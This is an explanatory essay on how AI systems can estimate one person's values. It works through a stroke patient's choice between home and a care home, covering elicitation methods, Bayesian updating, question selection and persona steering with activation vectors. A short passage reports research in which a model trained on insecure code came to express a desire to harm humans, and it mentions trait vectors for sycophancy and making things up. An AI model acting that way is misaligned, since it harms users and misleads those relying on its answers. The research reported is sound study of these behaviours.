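# Learning One Person's Values So That an AI Can Act on Them: Preference Elicitation and Persona Matching

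## What it takes for an AI to act on one person's values

An AI that makes decisions for someone needs an estimate of what that person values. Preference elicitation and persona matching are two ways to produce one. Preference elicitation means asking the person questions and fitting a mathematical model to the answers. Persona matching means adjusting a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, until it makes the same choices as the person. Both are part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, but they are narrower than most alignment work because they deal with a single person's values.

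Suppose a stroke has left a patient unable to speak or follow a conversation. She can go home with visiting nurses and probably live about two years, or move into a care home with round-the-clock staff and probably live about five. She left no instructions, and an AI has to say which she would want.

Doctors and relatives already face decisions like this one. Most people never write an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments they would accept if they lost the ability to decide. The 2025 review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that even when a directive exists, it often fails to cover the dilemma that arises. In either case, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen. The main alternative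 is to choose whatever best serves the patient's interests, but that gives little help here. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) observes that in many such cases no option is medically superior, so the answer depends on how the patient would weigh a longer life against a better one.

### Why the average person's values are not enough

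Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy. It is unclear why relatives get this wrong, but one reason may be that they project their own preferences onto the patient. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) found that people tended to predict that their partner would decide much as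 they would themselves.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule, which predicts that any patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. The rule uses no information about the patient's character or history. On a set of comparatively easy scenarios, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the surrogates. This is a serious argument for using the average, because if a rule about Americans in general predicts as well as a spouse does, it is not obvious what an estimate of one person's values would add.

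It would add accuracy for people who differ from the majority. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, studied 5,373 older adults in the United States, 69% of whom would reject all life-prolonging treatment in scenarios of severe disability or pain. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone is right about that 69% and wrong about the rest. People also differ in their attitudes to care homes. *Choosing care homes as the least preferred place to die* (2014) surveyed 9,344 adults in seven European countries, and the share who named a care home as the place they would least like to die ranged from 18.9% in Flanders to 41.5% in the Netherlands. Relias Media's *‘We’d rather die than live in a nursing home’* describes a study of seriously ill hospital patients in which 30% said they would rather die than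 live permanently in a nursing home. If the stroke patient belongs to that minority, acting on the average answer could give her five years of a life that she regarded as worse than death.

Relying on the average also raises a moral objection, which would stand even if the average were always right. Rid and Wendler, two bioethicists, proposed predicting patients' wishes from survey data on people like them, and critics replied that deciding this way does not respect the patient as an individual. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, distinguishes accuracy from justification. In her example, people who order Chinese food and watch horror films also tend to refuse life support. A prediction from those habits might match what the patient would have chosen, but it would not be based on anything she cared about. If the only aim is to give her what she would have chosen,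 the most accurate method is acceptable, whatever it relies on. The objection matters if the decision should also be hers in some further sense.

### Deference in two directions

To defer to someone is to let their judgment settle a question. People defer to the AI if the hospital lets its answer stand, while the AI defers to the patient if it gives the answer that follows from her values, even if its training might favour another. An AI can also defer to a person by asking them.

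Most discussion of deferring to AI concerns much larger stakes than one patient's care. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks of AI and making strategic decisions. People might also defer on only some tasks and keep others under close control, or let AI systems settle questions in one domain while humans still do the work in another. Even when people defer the most, the stated aim is to keep humans in charge of "longer-run values-loaded decision making". The choice between home and care home also depends on values. People can let an AI work out the answer without letting it choose the values, but only if it has an estimate of the patient's values.

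Even an AI that leaves the decision with the person may need an estimate of that person's values, because someone has to choose which questions to ask. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note, describes the AI as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker" that asks clarifying questions before it gives advice. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) describes a proposed tool, PrefList, that would help people record their wishes while they still can. In its example, a man's answers about his health indicate that his cancer may return, so PrefList asks whether his wishes would change if he had a year to live. When he answers that they would not, it asks about a month. PrefList uses its model of the man only to select questions, and his doctors never use the model directly. A biased model could still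 do harm by selecting questions whose answers reveal little.

The stroke patient can no longer answer questions, so an AI can defer to her only by acting on an estimate of her values.

### Choices, preferences, values and considered judgment

Suppose that some years before the stroke she turned down a place in a care home near her daughter. That choice was a single act based on a preference, which is a ranking of one option over another. She ranked her own house above that care home. Economists call preferences inferred from people's choices "revealed preferences."

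Her values are what she cares about across many situations, such as her independence, the company of her family, or not being a burden. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from values and reasons. The patient's refusal of the care home, and the preference behind it, can therefore support different decisions today depending on why she refused. She may have prized running her own household. The stroke has made that impossible wherever she lives, so the old refusal would be weak evidence about what she would want now. But if she refused because the house held forty years of her marriage, that reason still holds.

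The data that developers use to train language models have the same gap. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) note that these data record which of two responses a user preferred but not why. To address this, they had a model infer what kind of person might prefer each response.

Knowing someone's general values is also not enough to determine what they would want in a particular case. In *Social and clinical determinants of preferences and their achievement* (2017), a study of 138 older people receiving palliative care in London, Dublin and New York, 54% put the quality of their remaining life first, 39% gave quality and length equal weight, and 3% put length first. But knowing that a patient puts quality first doesn't show whether she would find life better at home, where she would be alone between nurses' visits, or in a care home, where she would have company but live among strangers.

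A person's considered judgment is the one they would hold after more information and reflection. For example, after a trial week in the care home, the patient might have reversed her preference without changing her values. People disagree about whether an AI should aim for the judgment she would have reached that way or the choices she actually made.

### How the two methods produce an estimate

Preference elicitation would have begun while the patient could still answer, with a series of hypothetical choices between two options that differ in a few respects. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, for example, uses data that researchers synthesised from the real choices of patients in a study of cancer care. The data cover 50 patients with 48 questions each, and every question compares two treatments that differ in expected survival, long-term survival, health limitation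 and cost to the patient. A statistician fits a utility function to such answers, allowing for some error in them. The function gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. For the stroke patient, it would show how many years of life she would trade for living at home, and anyone could use it to compare two years in one place with five in the other.

Persona matching starts from a language model, which learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a vast amount of human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares such a model to an author. To continue a story about two former colleagues competing for the same job, the model must represent what each of them wants and how each is likely to behave. The paper uses "persona" to mean a character that the model can simulate in this way, with its traits, goals and values. Further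 training refines one persona, the helpful Assistant that chatbot users meet. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully this picture explains the behaviour of AI assistants, but persona matching requires only that a model can take on different characters and that these characters choose differently.

Researchers can also adjust a persona from inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to character traits. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers found patterns for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm and brought out each trait in the Assistant by injecting its pattern into the activations.

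In persona matching, a developer adjusts a model's persona until the model's choices agree with choices the person is known to have made. The developer can do this by changing the model's activations, by writing a description of the persona, or by training the model further on the person's own records. The model then answers the new question, home or care home, in character. *guardian angel*, an essay of 2026, proposes something similar for everyday use, a language model that emulates one user's personality, values and preferences to act for that user. Marchegiani's objection to models built from a patient's messages also applies here. When a language model lacks information about the individual, it falls back on patterns from its general training. Its answer then reflects the average person, but may sound just as much like the patient as before.

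### Three standards of success

The least demanding standard is that the estimate reproduces the choices it was based on. This is necessary but shows very little, since a list of the patient's past answers would meet the standard perfectly and be useless for any new question.

Predicting a person's choices is harder. To test an estimate of someone's values, researchers fit it to some of that person's real choices and check it against the rest. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, predicted patients' choices with 70.5% accuracy in one experiment. In another, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested several machine-learning techniques, without a language model's persona, on survey data from 1,811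 people in Switzerland. Earp and colleagues give its best accuracy as 70.6%. These results are close to the 68% that surrogates achieve, but the comparison is loose because the questions differed. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, point out that accuracy of around 70% came from data in which people's preferences were similar. An estimate of the average person could also score well on such data, so it remains unclear whether a language model can predict the choices of individuals who differ from one another.

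The most demanding standard is endorsement, which requires the AI to reach decisions that the person would accept as right for her. Predicting her answers accurately does not guarantee this. If the patient had always agreed to whatever her doctors suggested, and regretted it, a model could predict her every answer and still reach a decision she would not have accepted as right for her.

Nobody can test endorsement directly in her case, for reasons Earp and colleagues set out. She cannot confirm the answer now, and if she dies she never will. If she recovers, what she says may differ from what she would have said before, because the illness may have changed her. As the next-best test, they propose giving detailed scenarios to people who can still answer and comparing human and artificial predictors on the same questions. They also propose studying people close to losing capacity, comparing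 predictions from earlier data with the wishes those people express shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards. These tests still measure prediction of stated preferences, so any claim about endorsement has to be inferred from the results.

### Two assumptions behind both methods

Preference elicitation and persona matching both estimate a person's values from their choices. This requires the values to be identifiable, meaning that enough choices would, in principle, single out one set of values. This may not hold, because different values can produce the same choices. For example, *Impact on place of death in cancer patients* notes that terminally ill people may ask for hospital care to spare their relatives, and that a wish to die at home may be about the house itself or about a feeling of well-being among kind people, which a good care home might also provide.

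The other assumption is that the person's values remain stable between when the AI learns them and when it acts on them. This could fail because people change as their circumstances do. The same article cites research in which a quarter of the patients who had wanted to die at home changed their minds when death was imminent.

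## How preference elicitation turns answers into a model of what someone values

Preference elicitation works in a loop. An interviewer, human or software, decides which features of the options matter and asks the person to compare two options. Using a formula for how people choose, the interviewer converts the answer into evidence about the person's utility function and updates an estimate of it. The interviewer then uses the estimate to pick the next question, and stops when further answers would add too little to justify the effort.

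### Attributes and question formats

Attributes are the features that distinguish the options. For the stroke patient, the obvious ones are where she lives and for how long. Company, pain and the cost to her family could also matter, but each added attribute multiplies the number of possible outcomes. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied the choice of whether to have a prenatal test. Their five attributes were the type of test, the condition of the fetus, loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knows about the fetus, and whether she has a successful pregnancy later. These produced 108 combinations, and more than 70 remained after the researchers removed the impossible and very rare ones. Few people could rate that many outcomes carefully. If some attributes contribute to total utility independently of the others, researchers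 can write the utility function as a sum of smaller functions, which in this example cut the number of unknowns to 27.

A much simpler function is enough for the stroke patient. A year at home counts as 1 and a year in the care home as q, and that value is multiplied by the number of years. The interviewer only has to learn q. If q is 0.5, she would accept living half as long if she could live at home instead of in the care home.

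Health economists have two standard ways of asking about a quantity like q. In a time trade-off, the person chooses between a longer period in some state of health and a shorter period in full health, and the interviewer varies the shorter period until the two seem equally good. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked members of the public in London to choose between ten years with arthritis of the hip and some number of years in full health, which they changed one year at a time. Someone indifferent at seven years gave the condition a utility of 7/10. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* used the same ten-year format in 2022. If home replaced full health in the question, a patient who thought four years at home were as good as ten in care would have a q of 0.4.

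A standard gamble replaces the time trade-off's shortened life with a risk of death. The person can live in the state for certain, or take a gamble that leads to full health with probability P and to death otherwise. The interviewer varies P until the person is indifferent, and that value of P is the utility. Chajewska and colleagues give the example of a pill that sometimes cures a disabling condition and otherwise causes a painless death. The two methods can give different utilities for the same person. A patient might give up as much as half of her remaining years to live at home instead of in care, yet refuse any gamble with less than a 70% chance of getting her home. Her q would be 0.5 under the time trade-off and 0.7 under the standard gamble, because her fear of dying at once makes the care home look better in the gamble.

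Both formats need a series of questions to locate a single number. The questions also get harder near the point of indifference, where people's answers are least reliable. Chajewska and colleagues cite research in which the order of the values interviewers tried affected the result. An alternative is to ask for one comparison, treat the answer as imperfect evidence, and then choose whichever comparison would be most useful next.

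### What a single answer reveals

Suppose that the patient answered one such question before her stroke. Offered three years at home or six in a care home, she chose home. Taken literally, the answer means that 3 is greater than 6q, so q is below 0.5. But she may have been tired, or so close to indifferent that she could have said either. A choice model allows for this. The logistic model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that someone picks option A over option B as

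P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-b(u(A) - u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two options, and b sets how closely the person's choices follow her utilities. Only the difference between the utilities matters. If they are equal, the probability is one half whatever b is. When b is 1, she chooses the better option 73% of the time if it is better by one year at home, and 95% of the time if it is better by three. If b were 0, she would choose at random, and if it were very large, she would almost always choose the better option.

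For simplicity, suppose that q can only be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, that the three are equally likely before she answers, and that b is 1. If q is 0.25, six years in care are worth 1.5 years at home. Three years at home are then better by 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that she would choose them. If q is 0.5, the options are equally good and the probability is 0.50. If q is 0.75, six years in care are better by 1.5, and the probability that she would choose home by mistake is 0.18.

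Bayes' rule turns these figures into a new estimate:

P(q given the answer) = P(the answer given q) × P(q) / P(the answer)

The last term is the average of the three likelihoods, which is 0.50. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Value of q | Probability before the answer | Probability of choosing 3 years at home | Probability after the answer | Worth of 5 years in care, in years at home |
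|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 3.75 |

The probability of the middle value stays at one third, because a patient with that q was equally likely to choose either option.

The decision after the stroke is between two years at home and five in care. Before the answer, the average value of q was 0.5, so five years in care were worth 2.5 years at home and the care home was the better choice. After the answer, the average falls to 0.39, and five years in care are worth 1.97 years at home. Home is now the better choice, but only by 0.03 of a year, or about eleven days, which is far too small a margin to rely on.

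The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Chajewska and colleagues suggest estimating them from a database of similar people's utilities. If the patient came from a population more comfortable with care homes, an interviewer might start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the three values of q. After the same answer, the average value of q would be 0.46, and the recommendation would be the care home. Data from other people therefore strongly influences the estimate when someone has answered only a few questions, and its influence gradually shrinks as she answers more.

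### Choosing the next question

If the interview had continued, the interviewer could have chosen the next question by working out how much each possible question was likely to reveal. Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics, treats a question as an experiment and compares experiments before anyone runs them. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the field's most widely used measure, expected information gain, to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Expected information gain is the average amount by which an answer would reduce entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The entropy over the patient's three possible values of q was 1.58 bits before her answer and 1.38 bits after it.

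There is an equivalent formula that is easier to use:

expected information gain = entropy of the answer - average entropy of the answer if q were known

A good question is therefore one whose answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the patient's values. Suppose she is asked to choose between four years at home and ten in care. She would pick home with probability 0.82, 0.27 or 0.03, depending on q. Her answer is almost a coin toss at present, with an entropy of 1.00 bits, but knowing q would reduce the entropy to 0.68 bits on average, so the expected gain is 0.32 bits. If she is instead asked to choose between one year at home and one year in care, she would pick home with probability 0.68, 0.62 or 0.56. That answer is also fairly uncertain, but knowing q would barely reduce the uncertainty, so the expected gain is only 0.005 bits.

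A program that leaves out the second term can easily waste questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an interviewer who wants to know someone's taste in films and asks about ice cream. The answer is very hard to predict, so a program that looks only for unpredictable answers would ask the question, although the answer reveals nothing about the person's taste in films.

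Expected information gain still has a weakness as a guide to decisions, because it counts all information about q equally. Suppose the patient could expect ten years in the care home instead of five. Even at the lowest value of q, those ten years would be worth 2.5 years at home, more than the two she would have there. The question about four years and ten would still have an expected information gain of 0.32 bits, but no answer to it could change the decision.

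Chajewska and colleagues built their method around this point. Their program scores a question by its value of information, which is how much the answer would improve the decision on average. For the patient's real choice, the question about four years and ten has a value of 0.25 years at home, or about three months. If she again chose home, the recommendation would stand. If she chose care, the average q would rise to 0.51, the recommendation would switch to the care home, and she would avoid the expected loss from the wrong choice. If she were offered ten years of care, the question's value would be exactly zero.

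They tested the method on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women considering prenatal tests, estimating the starting probabilities from four-fifths of the women and trying out the questions on the rest. The program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, or 5.9 to 9.0 under a stricter stopping rule. Both are few for a model with 108 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the recommendations fell short of the best possible choice by 0.01 to 0.04 on average under the looser rule, but by 0.28 in the worst case. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the program treated each answer as a strict limit on the woman's utility, with no allowance for error, and the answers came from utilities already on file, so no woman could contradict herself.

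*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* makes the general argument for this approach, which is that an optimal decision seldom requires full knowledge of someone's preferences. An interviewer can ignore even relevant information if it would not improve the decision enough to justify the effort of obtaining it. But which information can be ignored depends on the decision, so an estimate from three questions about prenatal tests may be no use for a different choice by the same woman. It is much harder to say in advance which questions could matter for an AI that will act on someone's behalf in many situations nobody has listed.

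Some versions don't need starting probabilities. Wang and Boutilier use standard gamble questions to reduce the maximum regret, which is the most a person could lose by following a recommendation if their utilities turned out to be the least favourable to it. Before the patient has answered anything, choosing home could leave her worse off by up to 1.75 years at home, if q is 0.75, while choosing care could leave her worse off by at most 0.75, if q is 0.25, so a cautious interviewer would choose care. This method avoids guessing how common each value of q is, but an unlikely value can determine the recommendation as easily as a likely one.

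### Knowing when to stop

An interviewer needs a rule for when to stop, because tired people give worse answers. Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss from acting now falls below a chosen threshold. After the patient's first answer, recommending home has an expected loss of 0.38 years at home, or about four and a half months, because q may be one of the higher values. The question about four years and ten years would reduce this to about five weeks if she chose home and about eight weeks if she chose care. Whether the remaining loss is small enough to stop depends on how much more questioning the interviewer is willing to put her through.

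Computerized adaptive testing, which examiners developed to measure ability, has a different stopping rule. The test ends when the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimated ability, drops below a set limit. A common version uses the same logistic formula, with the candidate's ability in place of one utility and the test item's difficulty in place of the other. The program picks a harder item after a correct answer and an easier one after a mistake. In the simplest model, with b equal to 1, an item that the candidate has probability P of answering correctly contributes information of P(1 - P), which is largest when P is one half. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To bring it down to 0.3, a program would need about 45 items that the candidate has an even chance of answering correctly, or about 124 that she would get right nine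 times out of ten.

The same procedure can measure an attitude or a value, with survey questions in place of test items. It suits cases where the aim is a score on one scale and nobody yet knows what decision will depend on it. But it selects questions to make the score more precise, whether or not that precision would improve a decision, and it tends to choose questions that people find difficult. When a person is equally likely to give either answer, they are close to indifferent, and Chajewska and colleagues say answers are least reliable there. Their program usually asked questions well away from that point, by an average of 0.21 on the utility scale, which they count as an advantage because questions farther from indifference are easier to answer.

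*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bradley-Terry model of survey answers to predict how a person would answer questions it has not asked. At each step, it asks the question expected to reveal the most about those other answers. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the first question was expected to reveal, so some people may get more questions than others. On a large survey of values, this method achieved much more of the possible improvement in prediction than standard adaptive testing did.

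### Language models as interviewers

All of these methods start from a fixed list of attributes, but a language model can interview someone in ordinary language and bring up considerations that aren't on any list. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reported an early test of this idea. GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the interview, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for the person to judge. It then used the transcript to predict the person's verdicts on new cases. Some of the 388 participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed.

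The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three topics, although the study was too small to confirm this for the moral topic. Participants found most of the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph. The paragraphs may have done badly because people don't always know their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in .edu.

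GPT-4 used no utility function or explicit probabilities in this study. The researchers only instructed it to ask informative questions. Li and colleagues suggested adding an explicit measure of uncertainty, and Choudhury and colleagues later did so with a method they call BED-LLM. A language model first writes a varied list of hypotheses about the person, such as paragraphs describing possible tastes in films, and proposes several multiple-choice questions. For each hypothesis and question, the method reads off the probability that the model assigns to each answer. It uses these probabilities to compute the expected information gain of each question. It then asks the question with the highest gain, discards hypotheses that fit the answer poorly, generates new ones and repeats.

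The main test was the game of 20 Questions, where each game has a right answer. With six language models and 300 targets, BED-LLM's success rate was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than when the same models chose their own questions. With GPT-4o, for example, it rose from 45% to 93% for animals and from 34% to 64% for miscellaneous things. Without checks of hypotheses against earlier answers, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell to 25%. In one game, an earlier answer had established that the target was male, but a smaller model's candidates still included Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. A language model may therefore fail to take someone's answers into account even when they are in its prompt.

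The checking is cruder than Bayes' rule, though. BED-LLM rejects any hypothesis under which the observed answer had a probability below 0.2 and gives equal weight to the rest. Applied to the stroke patient, this would eliminate a q of 0.75, for which the probability was 0.18, and treat 0.25 and 0.5 as equally likely. Bayes' rule would keep all three values and favour the lowest. The difference may not matter much in a game with definite answers, but one careless answer from a person could eliminate the correct hypothesis. The program can generate that hypothesis again later, but would reject it again because of the same answer.

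Choudhury and colleagues also tested the method on taste in films, using 200 written profiles. One language model played the person in each profile, and another asked it five questions and then recommended ten films. The first model rated each film from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the profile. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from ordinary prompting, but the advantage was less striking than in 20 Questions. Choosing the questions whose answers were hardest to predict, without the correction for irrelevant questions, did no better than ordinary prompting.

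BED-LLM uses what its language model has learned about people in general. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates from data how preferences correlate, and uses this to guess preferences it never asks about. Its system, CAPE, learns how someone wants an AI assistant to explain things. For instance, if a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE raises its estimate of how likely the user is to want formal definitions, and asks about those next. CAPE considers 15 criteria for each task and can ask five questions to find the two to four that a typical user cares about.

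The tests covered medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning. On a scale where 0 is a response written without any knowledge of the user and 100 is one written with the user's full profile, CAPE scored an average of 80.8. A language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good final responses) scored 68.5. CAPE's statistical model has about 12,000 adjustable numbers and the language model has eight billion, so model size doesn't explain the language model's lower score. The language model tended to learn a fixed list of questions, and on the mathematics problems it asked every user the same ones.

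A program that asks nothing and assumes that every user has average preferences scored about 75.5, and CAPE did only about five points better after five questions. Choosing the questions adaptively contributed little to that gain, since five well-chosen questions did about as well as six random ones. Most of the gain came from the correlations between preferences. Without them, CAPE stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. These correlations are least reliable for people with unusual combinations of values. For example, if a devout person held liberal views on assisted dying, the program would infer one from the other and get it wrong.

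Language models played all the users in these experiments, so the results don't show that BED-LLM or CAPE works on real people. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users would add noise, inconsistency and changing preferences. Li and colleagues had already compared simulated participants with real ones and found that GPT-4 imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions, which are much closer to decisions like the stroke patient's. The two experiments are good evidence that explicit probabilities help a program ask better questions, but much weaker evidence that five questions would be enough to learn what a person values.

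### Learning from behaviour instead of answers

The stroke patient can't answer any more questions, but she has left a long record of what she did. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates utilities from records like hers. It searches for a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, that would explain the recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time.

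One common approach applies Bayes' rule to a person's behaviour, as an interview applies it to their answers. For each candidate reward function, the program calculates the expected total reward of each available action. It then calculates how probable the person's actual behaviour would have been, using a version of the logistic formula in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(b × expected total reward). It raises the probability of candidates that make the behaviour likely and lowers the probability of the others.

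Suppose that after each of four hospital stays, the patient went home early when she could have recovered in a care home. If q were close to 1, someone in her position would have accepted the extra help at least once or twice, so her behaviour suggests a lower q. This evidence is useful because she had to live with these choices, whereas a bad answer to an interview question has no consequences for her. Collecting it also requires no effort from her.

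Actions are difficult to interpret because the program needs information about the long-term consequences she expected. Going home early may have carried a serious risk of a fall. If she knew about the risk, her choice shows a strong attachment to home. A program that assumes she knew will overestimate that attachment if nobody told her. The program also needs information about her options. Perhaps the care home was full on two of the four occasions, so she had no choice on those occasions. An interviewer controls both the options and their consequences by stating them in the question.

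An interviewer can also design a question to distinguish between two values of q, while a choice that would do so may never come up in everyday life. In a variant called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person knows that the machine is learning from her and can act in ways that make her values clearer. Her behaviour is then more like a set of answers, but this requires her to take part.

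### What the calculation takes for granted

The estimate of the patient's values can be wrong if it leaves out an attribute that matters to her. When she chose three years at home, she may have pictured herself gardening and having neighbours in. After the stroke, living at home means long hours alone between nurses' visits. The calculation uses the same q for both situations because it doesn't include company as an attribute. Asking her more questions about years and places would make q more precise but wouldn't reveal the error.

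The form of the utility function also matters. Multiplying q by the number of years assumes that being in care reduces the value of every year by the same proportion. Health economists call this constant proportional trade-off, and *The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement* lists it among the problems of the time trade-off. But she might object to moving mainly because she would lose her house, and that loss would be the same however long she lived afterwards. Her old answer would then settle the new decision. Choosing six years in care over three at home would give her three extra years in exchange for losing the house, and so would choosing five in care over two at home. If three extra years weren't enough before, they aren't enough now. Under the proportional form, this doesn't follow, because a patient with a q of 0.45 would choose three years at home over six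 in care, but five years in care over two at home.

The recommendation also depends on the choice model describing her mistakes correctly. If her choices followed her utilities more loosely, with b at 0.5 instead of 1, the average q after the same answer would be 0.44. Five years in care would then be worth 2.2 years at home, and the recommendation would change back to the care home. A single answer contains no information about b, so the interviewer has to estimate it from other people or ask her many more questions. The logistic model also assumes that mistakes are random and tend to cancel out. Someone who gives the answer she thinks her daughter wants to hear makes the same mistake every time, and more answers only narrow the program's estimate around the wrong value.

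Finally, using Bayes' rule to combine the answers assumes that they all reflect one utility function, and the arthritis study by Matza and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. In its second phase, 101 people valued the same health states over ten years and over roughly the rest of their expected lives. With the standard gamble, the average utility of severe arthritis was 0.44 over ten years and 0.36 over the longer period, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With the time trade-off, the averages were 0.39 and 0.33. The effect in any one person could be larger, smaller or absent, but differences of this size are enough to change the decision in the patient's case. Five years in care are better for her than two at home only if q is above 0.4, so she should go to the care home if q is 0.44 but go home if it is 0.36.

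## How a model's persona dimensions are tuned to reproduce a person's choices

Persona matching also fits numbers to a person's answers, but these numbers change which character a language model takes on. Nobody has to list the relevant attributes beforehand, because the model has learned from human writing which choices tend to go together. The result is harder to check than a utility function because there is no q to inspect.

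### Why a language model has personas to select from

Marks and colleagues think that a language model learns many characters from human writing and that later training mostly selects one of them. They call this the persona selection model. It predicts that training a model on a particular answer should make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Some odd experimental results fit this prediction. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also expressed a desire to harm humans. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. When researchers changed the training prompts to explicitly ask for insecure code, the model no longer became malicious, since writing bad code on request is not evidence of a bad character.

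Persona matching relies on the same inference from an answer to the character behind it, so a few of the patient's choices could help predict many others. The risk is that the model also infers traits she doesn't have. If people in the training text who refuse care homes also tend to distrust doctors, fitting the model to her refusal could produce a persona that turns down treatment she would have accepted.

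Marks and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They named these directions persona vectors. Instructions in the prompt, examples of the trait and further training all shifted the activations along the same directions. Writing a description of the patient and adding a vector to the activations may therefore change the same thing, so it is reasonable to compare the two methods.

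The model already has a persona before tuning, though. In 2025 work that Marks and colleagues also describe, Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis" in the activations, with the default Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human characters. Without adjustment, a model would presumably answer the question about home and care much as such a professional would. Some conversations, especially emotional ones, also caused models to drift away from the Assistant's usual position. If a developer fits a persona using dry survey questions, it might therefore shift during a long conversation with the patient's distressed daughter.

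### Settings for named traits

The simplest persona dimension is a named trait. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ten such dimensions, one for each end of the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used the extraction procedure Chen and colleagues developed for persona vectors.

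To find the vector for "outgoing", the researchers first have a language model write five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction for outgoing behaviour and one for the opposite. The language model also writes forty questions likely to bring out the difference, half for extracting the vector and half for testing it. The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of instruction while the researchers record its activations. They average the activations from the outgoing answers and subtract the average from the other answers to get the vector v.

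To use the vector, they add a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer of the model:

new h = h + a × v

Setting the number a to zero leaves the model unchanged. A positive value strengthens the trait and a negative value weakens it. GPT-4.1-mini, another language model, rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers expressed each trait.

| Trait | a = -1 | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
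| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The first two dials work well over a wide range. The model was already so dependable that the third could only reduce that trait. The fourth had little effect, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training. Matching the stroke patient with these dials would be hard if she had wanted her savings spent on her own comfort, no matter how little that left for her daughter.

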